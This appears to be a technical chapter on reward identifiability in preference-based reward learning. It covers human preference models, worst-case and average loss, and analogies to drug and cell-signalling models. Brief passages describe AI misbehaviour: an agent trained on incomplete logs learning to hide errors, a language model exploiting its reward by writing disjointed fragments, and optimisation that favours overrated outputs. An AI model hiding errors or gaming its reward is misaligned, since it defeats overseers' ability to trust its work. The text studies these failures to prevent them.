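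In the third case, people make no mistakes. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one is equally likely to give a prize or a loss of 10. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. Someone who compares outcomes by summed reward always ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, so their choices don't reveal which action is better. Someone who judges by regret prefers the risky action when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it led to the loss.

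These theorems concern only the optimal policy. Summed reward can be the more informative model for identifying the reward function itself, because noisy comparisons by summed reward can distinguish reward functions that differ only by shaping. Comparisons by regret cannot do this, because regret depends only on advantages, which shaping doesn't change.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers ran a study in which they knew the reward. Participants learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid that showed rewards in dollars. The van gained $50 when it reached its destination and lost $50 when it hit a sheep, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the reward by smaller amounts. After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812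 preferences from 50 participants.

They fitted only the scale of the rewards and tested each model on held-out choices. The loss is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better:

| Human model | Loss on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Both options always equally likely | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model clearly fitted better. Over 1,812 preferences, a difference of 0.05 adds up to about 90 units of log-likelihood, which is a lot even allowing for similar answers from the same participant. But neither model predicted individual choices very well. A loss of 0.57 means that a model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the choice the person made. Part of the loss was unavoidable, since participants could answer "same", and no model can score below 0.69 on those answers.

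The researchers also learned reward functions from the participants' choices. With large samples, both the regret model and the summed-reward model led to nearly optimal policies, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With small samples, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected extra pairs specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without those pairs it led to policies worse than random behaviour.

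The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. This was difficult from most positions in the game, but the regret model still fitted better. It might do worse in tasks that raters don't understand well.

### Training people to fit the model

Instead of finding a model that fits people, researchers can try to make people fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing so without changing what participants wanted:

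- They showed participants the summed reward or regret of each clip. Participants then followed the chosen model closely, but this works only if researchers already know the reward function.
- They trained participants to apply one of the models, which also made choices conform closely. When participants had to apply their training to a new task, though, their choices didn't conform at all to one of the models. The researchers suspect that the procedure was too tiring.
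- They changed only the question that participants answered. This moved choices towards the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

Whether raters judge the outcome or the decision matters most when luck is involved. If a van takes a foolish risk and nothing goes wrong, a rater could reasonably praise the outcome or criticise the decision. An analyst who doesn't tell raters which to judge may get a mixture of both.

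Training people to follow a model could make an identifiability theorem apply to them, but researchers must know a task's reward to confirm that the training worked. The benefit for current language models may also be limited. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most preference data concern single answers, for which the models of human preference largely coincide, and they expect their approach to matter more for longer tasks.

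They also cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train an AI system. An annotator might, for example, choose the more cautious answer because they think a machine should be cautious, even though they prefer the other. The analyst would then learn about the annotator's standards for machines instead of how useful the annotator found the answers.

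### Checks that can expose a wrong model

The simplest check is to test the human model's predictions on choices that the analyst held back. This distinguished regret from summed reward in the delivery game because the researchers knew the reward and could adjust only its scale. The check is much weaker when the reward is unknown. In the example of the robot and the door, rewards of 0 and −2 correctly predict every further choice on that floor, even though the human model is wrong.

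Held-out choices are more useful if they come from a different situation. Suppose the analyst moves the door to the opposite side of the floor. A step towards the new door has zero regret, so the person picks it over nothing 50% of the time. The analyst's reward function still gives that step −2 because it leads away from the old door, so it predicts that the person will pick the step only 12% of the time. A few dozen choices would expose the error.

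Another option is a posterior predictive check. The analyst draws many reward functions from the posterior, uses each to simulate choices for the pairs that people compared, and checks whether the real choices look like the simulated ones. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of similar answers and tend to favour whichever comes first. A Bradley–Terry model that ignores the order would predict that the first answer wins between about 470 and 530 times. If that answer wins 600 times, the model does not fit the data.

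Checking how often each answer wins would probably not reveal that the human model is wrong, because Bradley–Terry fits tend to reproduce those totals whether or not the model is right. Xing's test, which checks whether log-odds add up around loops of comparisons, is more demanding.

Even a demanding comparison of simulated and real choices can fail to reveal a wrong human model. In the example with the logs, the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the rater's expectation for each log as its score. The simulated choices would therefore match the real ones in every respect, but training the agent on the fitted reward would teach it to hide errors.

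Here the analyst needs a different kind of feedback, and could get it by showing raters the full record of what the agent did for some pairs. If a rater likes an empty log but rejects the same behaviour after seeing the hidden failure, then the model that assumes raters have full information is wrong. Full records take longer to judge, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few such evaluations with many quicker ones.

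An annotator who favours long answers could judge some pairs of answers again with more time and reliable sources. If they now choose short, accurate answers, their earlier choices probably didn't reflect what they wanted. But the conflict alone doesn't show which judgement to trust. Most analysts would trust the slower one, on the normative assumption that people judge better when they know more.

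Agreement between types of feedback is weaker evidence than conflict. Demonstrations would be consistent with the analyst's false reward for the robot, because rewards of 0 and −2 are a shaped version of −1 and −1, and shaping doesn't change demonstrations. No combination of behavioural data can rule out the reversed pair, in which a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always acts against their own wishes, because that pair predicts the same choices, demonstrations and statements as the true pair.

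## When an undetermined reward does harm

Even with the right human model, feedback often leaves several reward functions in the feasible set. Whether that does harm depends on how the analyst will use the reward. The person in the three-room house always goes to the kitchen, so their behaviour can't show whether they like the hall better than the bedroom. A robot that chooses rooms for them in that house would need this information only if the kitchen were closed, for example by a flood.

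### Ambiguity tolerance

Skalse and colleagues describe a use of the reward in the same way as a data source. As before, f(R) is everything the analyst could learn from unlimited data if R were the true reward function. Let g(R) be the answer the analyst needs, such as the optimal policy under R. The data are sufficient for this use if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

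Failing to identify the reward function does no harm in a given use exactly when all the reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same answer.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from an intermediate result is at least as ambiguous as that result. For example, if an analyst records which option won more often but not the percentages, no later calculation can recover how strong the preference was.

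### The best policy in the same environment

Most of the data sources covered so far are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the feedback came from. These include noisy comparisons, the exact returns of episodes, and demonstrations by optimal, Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy people. Shaping and S′-redistribution leave the optimal policy unchanged, so it doesn't matter here that full episodes can't distinguish rewards of 1 and 0 from rewards of 10 and −10.

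Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. In a deterministic environment, the order is enough to identify the best policy, which is the one that leads to the top-ranked episode. In a random environment, the same policy can lead to different episodes, so choosing between policies requires knowing how much better one episode is than another, as in the earlier gamble between a prize and a loss of 10.

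Knowing which policy is best may not be enough, because training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies. Noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons of full episodes do this, since the reward changes they cannot detect shift every policy's expected return by the same amount. Optimal demonstrations do not preserve the order, and in the three-room house they leave open whether a robot that sometimes strays into the hall is better or worse than one that sometimes strays into the bedroom.

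### A change of environment

A reward function is most useful where nobody has demonstrated the right behaviour, but that is also where ambiguity can do the most damage. Suppose that an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and that demonstrations have shown its expected reward to be 1. The action then moves to a new environment, where the chance of reaching A is only 10%:

| Reward for reaching A | Reward for reaching B | Average when A has a 50% chance | Average when A has a 10% chance |
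|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 127.25 | −125.25 | 1 | −100 |
| −122.75 | 124.75 | 1 | 100 |

If the alternative is to do nothing, for a reward of 0, the best choice is the same for every row in the old environment but differs between rows in the new one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the transition probabilities change. We can assign any number to each action whose probabilities differ between the two environments, and some reward function will fit the old environment as well as the true one does while giving each of those actions its assigned number as its expected reward in the new environment. For each action, the proof treats the rewards for the possible next states as unknowns in two linear equations, one for the expected reward in each environment. The equations always have a solution because two different lists of probabilities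 that each add up to 1 can't be multiples of each other.

The theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards. If A's chance fell only from 50% to 49%, an average of −0.6 would require rewards of 81 and −79. An analyst who knew that all rewards lie between −10 and 10 could conclude the new average is between 0.82 and 1.18. If A's chance fell to 10%, the average could be anywhere from −6.2 to 8.2 under the same limits. So an analyst who can bound the rewards is fairly safe from small changes in the environment but not from large ones.

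The theorem also requires rewards that may vary with the next state. Otherwise, the action in the table would have a reward of 1 wherever it led. Modellers can often avoid this dependence by adding states such as "has just spilled the drinks" and attaching the reward to those. Skalse and colleagues point out that this may not help someone inferring a reward, because they may have no data on the added states.

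"Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning" concludes that a very wide range of data sources, including all three kinds of demonstrations, is too ambiguous for transfer to new environments. Noisy comparisons of full episodes do better because they can detect S′-redistribution. Shaping goes undetected, but it doesn't change the best policy in any environment with the same discount factor. The comparisons also leave undetermined the rewards of steps that were unreachable in the original environment, some of which may be possible in the new one. If the reachable states are very different, the learned reward there will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

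An analyst who knows the new transition probabilities can use the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues to check whether the remaining ambiguity matters under them, without relying on such general results.

### Measuring the loss

Ambiguity tolerance is all or nothing. Suppose the feasible set contains just two reward functions, which score three answers to a prompt as follows:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
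|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function R₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward function R₂ | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The two disagree about the best answer, so the data fail the test. Yet choosing answer 1 can cost at most 0.01.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use an example like this to argue for measuring how much harm the ambiguity could do. They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the reward function. The constraint might be that a demonstrated policy is within 0.1 of optimal, that one episode's return is at least as high as another's, or that a certain step is worth 80% of a certain episode. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy every constraint, so each new piece of feedback either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged.

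A use consists of a set of possible outputs and a loss L(R, x), which measures how bad output x is if R is the true reward function. If the output is a policy, the loss is the best achievable return minus that policy's return. If the output is an estimate of how much someone prefers one policy to another, the loss is the error of the estimate. The analyst then chooses the minimax output, whose largest loss over the feasible set is as small as possible. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. If it is too high, the analyst has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

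In the example with three answers, the suggested policy of choosing answers 1 and 2 with equal probability would lose 0.5 on average if R₁ is true. The minimax policy picks answer 1 about 99% of the time and answer 2 otherwise, with an expected loss of just under 0.01 whichever reward function is true.

When the output is a reward function, their minimax choice may lie outside the feasible set. If the loss is the distance between reward functions, the guess with the smallest worst-case loss here is the point halfway between R₁ and R₂, which the feedback has already ruled out as the true reward function. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treat it as the true one.

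A looser standard can also make learning easier. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* aims for a reward function that approximately preserves how a player responds to others, rather than the player's exact reward function. Its error bound for exact recovery gets worse as the player's rarest action becomes rarer, because the analyst has to estimate how often the player takes that action.

### An algorithm and a small experiment

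No single simple algorithm can solve every problem of this kind, so Lazzati and Metelli developed Rob-ReL for one of them, estimating how much better one policy is than another by the human's standards. Rob-ReL accepts near-optimal demonstrations and noiseless comparisons between episodes or between policies. It searches the feasible set for the smallest difference m and the largest difference M in the two policies' expected returns. Its estimate is the midpoint (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is half the range, (M − m)/2.

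The policies and transition probabilities are estimated from finite data, so the computed range may be slightly wrong. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the estimate's error is at most the uninformativeness plus a small ε, and the reported uninformativeness is within ε of the correct value. The number of recorded episodes needed grows as 1/ε² and polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and time steps. The proof assumes that some reward function satisfies all the constraints with some margin, and a smaller margin requires more data. Recording more episodes of the same policies reduces only ε, so the analyst needs feedback that adds a new constraint to reduce the uninformativeness.

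In their experiment, a simulated person called Alice watches an agent drive along a three-lane road for five steps. She values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm must estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The algorithm receives one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of episodes, all consistent with her rewards.

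The feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL therefore estimated 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Its actual error was 0.19. An arbitrary member of the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64, twice the guaranteed limit. But the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback didn't determine which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used the exact policies and transition probabilities, so it illustrates the minimax choice but doesn't test the algorithm on limited data.

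### The worst case for accuracy and length

The same calculation works for the accuracy-and-length example, where unlimited data showed only that θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. If answer A in a new pair is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than answer B, their rewards differ by θ₁ − θ₂. That difference can take any value even when θ₁ + θ₂ = 2, so the worst-case loss is infinite.

The analyst has to add a limit on the weights. If neither weight can be negative, the gap lies between −2 and 2, so the minimax estimate is 0, with a worst-case error of 2. If the weights may go as low as −1, the gap lies between −4 and 4 and the worst-case error doubles. The data are the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from the analyst's assumption. For a pair like those in the data, with answer A 0.5 more accurate and 0.5 longer, the gap is exactly 1 under either limit and the loss is zero.

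The amount of feedback needed depends on how the reward function will be used. Suppose new comparisons establish only that the annotator prefers answer A in the new pair. With non-negative weights, the gap must now lie between 0 and 2. An analyst can now choose A without loss, because every feasible reward function favours it, but could still be wrong by 1 when estimating the gap.

### Worst case or average?

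Instead of guarding against the worst case, an analyst with a posterior can minimise the average loss. Suppose there are only two possibilities for the annotator. The weights are (2, 0) with a probability of 90%, so that only accuracy matters, or (0, 2) with a probability of 10%, so that only length matters. The analyst must choose an answer from the new pair:

| Choice | Loss if only accuracy matters | Loss if only length matters | Average loss |
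|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, short answer | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Inaccurate, long answer | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Toss a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The accurate answer has the lowest average loss. The coin toss has the smallest worst-case loss, but its average loss is five times as high.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against the worst reward function in a set. It warns that too broad a set makes the policy overly cautious and the worst-case reward implausible, so it restricts the set to weighted sums of interpretable features. This excludes many strange reward functions, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity between accuracy and length, because the reward in that case was already a weighted sum.

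Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, came to favour averaging when demonstrations must guide behaviour in a new environment. They object that worst-case policies can be too conservative and are generally hard to compute. The worst-case loss is also infinite unless the rewards are limited, and it isn't clear what bias a given limit introduces. Averaging is much simpler, since the analyst only has to plan with the average reward function, as Ramachandran and Amir recommended. This also minimises the average loss, even in a new environment and under constraints on the policy, because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so averaging returns over reward functions gives the same result as averaging the rewards first.

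However, averaging over reward functions requires weights, and equal weights can favor some choices over others. Suppose a person can go home, which ends the episode, or go to a café and then order tea or coffee. If the rewards for going home, entering the café, tea and coffee are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going to the café is optimal about 62% of the time because the person can pick the better of two drinks there. An analyst who chose this prior to express ignorance would in effect be assuming that people probably prefer going to the café. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the usual uniform prior has this kind of bias in some environments.

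They propose a prior that limits the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards, and prove that it favours no policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Under this prior, the average reward function for an optimal demonstrator gives 1 to each demonstrated action and 0 to the alternatives in the same state. For the Boltzmann-rational person in the three-room house with β = 1, it gives 0, −1 and −2 for going to the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom, which are the advantages of those actions.

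An agent that plans with this average mostly copies the demonstrator. In simulations on a grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the movement actions, and the agent still tried to repeat the demonstrated actions in the states that the demonstrator had visited. That is reasonable if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but if they were moving right to reach a particular square, they would want the agent to choose the opposite action. The prior may also no longer be neutral in the new environment.

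Averaging is the better choice when the probabilities are based on evidence, such as earlier studies of similar annotators, and the analyst can tolerate an occasional large loss. The 90% in the example would justify choosing the accurate answer if it came from such studies. If it came from a prior chosen for convenience, the average loss of 0.2 would be no more reliable than that prior, and more comparisons of the original kind could never correct the prior. The worst-case approach makes more sense when a mistake would be disastrous or irreversible, though the analyst still has to justify the limits on the reward.

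### Why optimisation makes the problem worse

Feasible reward functions agree about comparisons like those in the data, so if a learned reward function fits the data well, any large errors it makes are on other kinds of comparisons. Training a policy searches for options with a high learned reward. An option can score highly because it is good or because the learned reward function overrates it, so the search favors overrated options over underrated ones. The stronger the search, the more likely it is to end on an option unlike any in the data, to which other feasible reward functions would give a very different score.

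Suppose that the learned weights are (0, 2), which fit the original accuracy-and-length pairs perfectly. A language model now writes several answers to a prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest learned reward. Among these answers, accuracy and length vary independently, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the average rewards of the answer that the system picks, calculated for this example:

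| Answers to pick from | Learned reward | True reward if the weights are (1, 1) | True reward if the weights are (2, 0) | True reward if the weights are (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0 | −3.2 |

All these weights predict the same choices in the original pairs. When the system has only one answer to pick from, the weights also agree on average about its reward. Given 1,000 answers, the system picks a very long one of ordinary accuracy. As the number of answers grows, the learned reward of the chosen answer keeps rising, but an annotator who dislikes length gets steadily worse answers. Bou and colleagues trained a language model on their first-round reward, and it wrote disjointed fragments to avoid toxic words. It may have exploited a similar gap in the data.

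The harm depends on which weights from the feasible set the search uses. If the learned weights were (1, 1), the system would weight accuracy and length equally, and the answer picked from 1,000 would have an average true reward of 4.6 under every set of weights in the table. The search would then push only in the direction that the data determine. Averaging over the posterior gives weights of (1, 1) if both priors are the same. But if the prior on length is three times as wide, the average weights are (0.2, 1.8), and the search again selects mostly for length.

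Developers often penalise a policy for moving far from the language model it started from. This weakens the search, much like picking from four answers instead of 1,000, but it doesn't show whether length is worth pursuing. New comparisons between answers the search favours and answers it rejects would show this, because they set long answers against more accurate ones, which the original data never did.

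## How reward functions differ from the parameters of physical models

The distinction between structural and practical identifiability comes from models of physical systems, such as drugs in the body and reactions in cells. Most of the mathematics applies unchanged to rewards, but someone who can't determine how fast the body eliminates a drug usually has remedies that an analyst of human feedback lacks.

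### Where the two concepts come from

In *Classical structural identifiability methodology applied to low-dimensional dynamic systems in receptor theory*, White, Rottschäfer and Bridge (2023) trace the study of structural identifiability to Kalman's work on linear systems in control theory. Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the concept in *On Structural Identifiability*. They asked how much measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal about its internal structure, and which experiments would uniquely determine its internal couplings. They paid particular attention to compartmental models, which treat a system as a set of connected containers, such as the gut and the bloodstream.

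Nihtilä and Virkkunen wrote about the practical identifiability of growth models in 1977, but the term stayed vague. In *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009) defined a parameter as practically non-identifiable if its profile likelihood has a peak but levels off on at least one side.

By 2021, Wieland and colleagues considered detecting structural failures of identifiability in such models a solved problem, and thought practical failures were harder to deal with. Research on reward functions is less advanced. For example, nobody has fully worked out what comparisons of trajectory segments of limited length can reveal about a reward function.

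### A drug in the blood

A patient swallows a tablet containing a dose D. A fraction F of the drug reaches the bloodstream, at a rate kₐ, and the body eliminates it at a rate kₑ. The volume of distribution V converts the amount of drug in the body into a concentration in the blood. Dividing White and colleagues' formula for the amount by V gives the concentration at time t:

C(t) = F·D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

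F and V appear only as a ratio, so doubling both leaves the curve unchanged. Swapping the two rates, kₐ and kₑ, also leaves it unchanged if we multiply V by kₑ/kₐ. The swap reverses the signs of kₐ − kₑ and the last bracket, which cancel, and the change in V keeps F·kₐ/V the same.

Here are four explanations of the same blood samples after a 500 mg tablet. White and colleagues supply the rates and the values 0.35 and 0.98 for F, while the volumes are invented:

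| kₐ per hour | kₑ per hour | F | V | Concentration just after 500 mg by injection into a vein | Half-life after that injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 10 litres | 50 mg/L | 2.8 hours |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 20 litres | 25 mg/L | 2.8 hours |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 3.6 litres | 140 mg/L | 1.0 hour |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 10 litres | 50 mg/L | 1.0 hour |

In every row, the concentration peaks 2.3 hours after the tablet, at 9.9 mg/L, and then follows the same decline. Taking more blood samples, or measuring them more precisely, therefore can't distinguish the rows.

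An intravenous dose can supply the information missing from a tablet's concentration curve. The whole dose D enters the blood at once, so the concentration at time t is (D/V)e^(−kₑt). Its starting value gives the volume of distribution V, and its rate of decline gives the elimination rate constant kₑ. If the body handles the drug in the same way by either route, the tablet's curve then gives the absorption rate constant kₐ and the fraction of the dose that reaches the bloodstream, F.

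Whether a parameter is identifiable depends on what the observer measures. White and colleagues' example assumes that the observer measures the amount of drug, so V plays no role and F has two possible values, 0.35 and 0.98. If the observer measures concentration instead and V is unknown, F has infinitely many possible values. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* warns against applying a textbook example's result to a model with different measurements. The same warning applies to citing a theorem about comparisons of all possible stretches when the data contain only comparisons of full episodes.

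### A protein with four flat profiles

Raue and colleagues studied how the hormone erythropoietin activates a protein called STAT inside cells. Activated STAT molecules form pairs, the pairs enter the nucleus, and the molecules later separate and leave it. The data contained the activated STAT and the total STAT outside the nucleus over time, both in arbitrary units. The model had seven unknown parameters, and the profile likelihood, which refits all the others for each value of one parameter, gave these results:

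| Parameter | Best value | 68% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Rate of leaving the nucleus | 2.6 | 1.4 to 6.0 |
| Rate of entering the nucleus | 0.32 | 0.07 to infinity |
| Pairing rate, initial STAT concentration, and two scaling constants | None, because the profiles are flat | Unlimited |

The four profiles are flat because the measurements are in arbitrary units, which contain no information about absolute concentration. Doubling the initial concentration while halving the pairing rate and both scaling constants therefore leaves the predicted measurements unchanged. The rate of entering the nucleus cannot be identified in practice, because the data set a lower limit on it but no upper limit. A standard approximation based on the likelihood's curvature at its peak wrongly gave an upper limit of 1.4.

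Raue and colleagues then simulated measuring the initial concentration, to within 10%, and the share of activated STAT that had formed pairs after 20 minutes. Knowing the absolute value of any one of the four linked parameters makes all four structurally identifiable. With the added measurements, the rate of entering the nucleus also had a finite interval, but the pairing rate was still practically non-identifiable.

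### What carries over to rewards

Both fields look for symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the data the same. STAT's concentration trades off against its pairing rate just as the reward's scale trades off against β, because the data determine only the product of each pair. The swapped absorption and elimination rates resemble Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, because in both cases two reversals cancel. But injecting the drug removes absorption from the problem, while no experiment on human behaviour removes the human's way of choosing.

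Flat likelihoods also mean the same thing in both fields, so the same diagnostics and the usual method of designing experiments work in both. Raue and colleagues vary a parameter along its profile, find the time and substance for which the model's predictions differ most, and suggest measuring there. In the accuracy-and-length example, this means collecting choices on pairs in which one answer is both more accurate and shorter, where the four candidate annotators' chances of choosing that answer ranged from 2% to 88%. The size of the difference also shows how precise a new measurement has to be. A handful of choices would distinguish 2% from 88%, but distinguishing 50% from 55% would take several hundred.

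### Sloppy models

Many physical models have parameters that are identifiable in principle but almost impossible to estimate. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and circadian rhythm. For each model, they computed how quickly its behaviour changes as the parameters move in different directions. This gives a list of eigenvalues, which play the same role as the squared singular values of a comparison matrix.

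In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, compared with about 100 times in the preference data where 1% of pairs separated accuracy from length. The eigenvalues were also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there was no natural cutoff between important and unimportant directions. Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models sloppy. They calculated that even with 100 times as many data points as parameters, each with a 10% error, many parameters in most models would have an upper confidence limit more than twice the lower one.

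A model can make precise predictions even when its parameters are poorly determined. An earlier model of growth signals in rat cells had 48 parameters and was fitted to 68 data points. After fitting, the 95% interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model precisely predicted what would happen when researchers blocked part of the signalling network, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions. They were precise because the data had determined the few combinations of parameters they depended on.

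Like reward models, physical models are reliable only for predictions that depend on well-determined combinations of parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues say that a prediction from the best-fitting parameters alone has little value, and that an uncertainty analysis is needed to show which predictions are reliable.

### Measuring a parameter another way

Researchers can often measure a physical parameter separately, which is its most obvious advantage. Biologists can measure absolute concentrations as well as the intravenous dose. *Lessons Learned from Quantitative Dynamical Modeling in Systems Biology* describes work on the same STAT pathway in which researchers measured absolute concentrations with serial dilutions and used separate experiments to find how strongly erythropoietin binds to its receptor.

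Physical laws can also rule out some parameter values. No more than the whole tablet can reach the blood, so F can't exceed 1. If V is known to be 10 litres and the first explanation of a curve has F = 0.5, swapping the rates would require F = 1.4, which is impossible. *Thermodynamically consistent Bayesian analysis of closed biochemical reaction systems* similarly uses the laws of thermodynamics to exclude impossible combinations of reaction rates. No comparable law limits how much a person can care about the length of an answer.

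An analyst inferring a reward function from comparisons can add ratings, interviews or demonstrations. These may break a symmetry that the comparisons leave, but they all come from the same person, and each type of data needs its own model of how that person produces it.

However, measuring parameters separately can still leave a model unable to make useful predictions. Gutenkunst and colleagues asked how precisely the parameters of the 48-parameter model would have to be measured, one at a time, to match its predictions. One prediction depended on 24 parameters, and all 24 would have to be correct to within about 25%, which would be difficult to achieve for even one parameter inside a living cell. If a single important rate were known only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless, even with precise values for the other 23. Values measured in a test tube may also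 differ from those in a cell.

Reward functions also differ little from physical parameters when the reward represents an amount of money, such as a firm's recorded profits or the price of a new bus engine.

### Calibrating the instrument

Suppose a laboratory's blood test reads 20% too low. The estimated volume of distribution after an injection will be 12.5 litres instead of the true 10, and taking more samples won't help. But the laboratory can prepare a solution with a known concentration, test it, and correct the error without knowing anything about the patient.

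The human model corresponds to the blood test, and calibrating it would require a person whose reward is already known. Researchers came close to this in the delivery game, where they set the rewards themselves. Relying on that study elsewhere means assuming people judge essays or medical advice the same way they judge deliveries on a grid.

An analyst can do a partial calibration by inserting factual errors into some answers and counting how many the annotators notice. This measures their attention, which would help with errors that are serious but hard to spot. It wouldn't measure how much an error matters to someone who has noticed it.

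Calibration in physical science also rests on assumptions. Pharmacologists usually calculate F by comparing total exposure after an oral dose with total exposure after an intravenous one. This works only if the body clears the drug equally well in both cases. *Application of Kirchhoff's Laws to pharmacologic and pharmacokinetic analyses* disputes that assumption for some slowly absorbed drugs, although textbooks generally accept it. Further experiments on the drug can test the assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the human model can't be tested this way without normative assumptions.

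### Conventions and facts

Some ambiguities in a reward function are matters of convention. A physicist can set the zero of potential energy at sea level or on a mountaintop, and every object will fall in the same way. The zero of the reward scale for answers is equally arbitrary, so it has no true value to discover. The volume of distribution, by contrast, has a definite value even if nobody can work it out from the data.

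Part of a reward function is an unknown fact if some choice the person might face depends on it, and a convention otherwise. By this test, the division of weight between accuracy and length is a fact. Shaping looks like a convention while the discount factor stays fixed, but in the two-room example it changed a less patient person's behaviour. The same change to a reward function can therefore be a convention for one use and a fact for another.

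Physical models also mix arbitrary parameters with meaningful ones. In the STAT model, the two scaling constants depend on the laboratory's arbitrary units and have no biological interest, while the concentration is a fact about the cell. The same symmetry links all three. A modeller can remove the flat profiles by setting the concentration to 1, but Wieland and colleagues warn that fixing a parameter in this way typically loses information about scale and can limit what the model can predict. An analyst takes the same risk by setting one action's reward to zero for convenience.

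So this difference is weaker than it first appears. The facts are still easier to recognise in biology, because nobody doubts that a cell contains a definite amount of STAT. It is less clear whether a person has a definite preference between a good poem and a mediocre computer program.

### Preferences that move when someone asks about them

Repeating a measurement reduces random error if the quantity stays the same. But an annotator who compares hundreds of answers may start to notice features they had ignored, or get tired.

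Suppose an annotator starts with weights of 2 on accuracy and 0 on length, then switches to 1 and 1 halfway through. For pairs in which answer A is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter, the chance of choosing A drops from 88% to 50%. An analyst who pools the choices finds that A was chosen about 69% of the time and infers a reward gap of 0.8. The gap was 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the estimate is wrong for both. More data from the same mixture would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

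Physical parameters, like preferences, can change. Eke (2026) points out in *Flip-Flop Pharmacokinetics in Pregnancy and the Future of Obstetric Pharmacology* that pregnancy alters how the body absorbs and eliminates drugs, that these effects vary as the pregnancy progresses, and that they reverse after birth. An estimate from one stage of pregnancy may therefore not hold later. But taking a blood sample hardly affects how fast the body eliminates a drug, whereas asking a question can itself make someone form or revise an opinion. Comparing early answers with late ones can reveal such a change, but not which preferences the analyst ought to use.

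### When there is no single reward to find

Developers often fit one reward function to choices from many people. Suppose that three groups of equal size rank answers A, B and C as follows:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

If two thirds of people prefer answer A to answer B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no reward function can reproduce these majorities, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward, even if nobody is indifferent between them. This fit is unique apart from the zero point, and its confidence intervals shrink as more people vote.

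Patients also differ, and a volume of distribution averaged over a population may fit no one in it. Each patient still has a volume, though, and a pharmacologist can estimate how it varies between patients. An analyst can similarly fit a separate reward function to each person or group. The developer still has to decide how to weigh one group's wishes against another's, and no amount of data about their choices would settle that.

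Fitted physical parameters don't always correspond to anything real either. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that a model with one signalling pathway may fit a cell that has two parallel ones. The fitted rate summarises both pathways without being the rate of either. Such a model can still help in planning experiments, just as an averaged reward can help in choosing answers on which all the groups broadly agree.

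### Predicting and choosing

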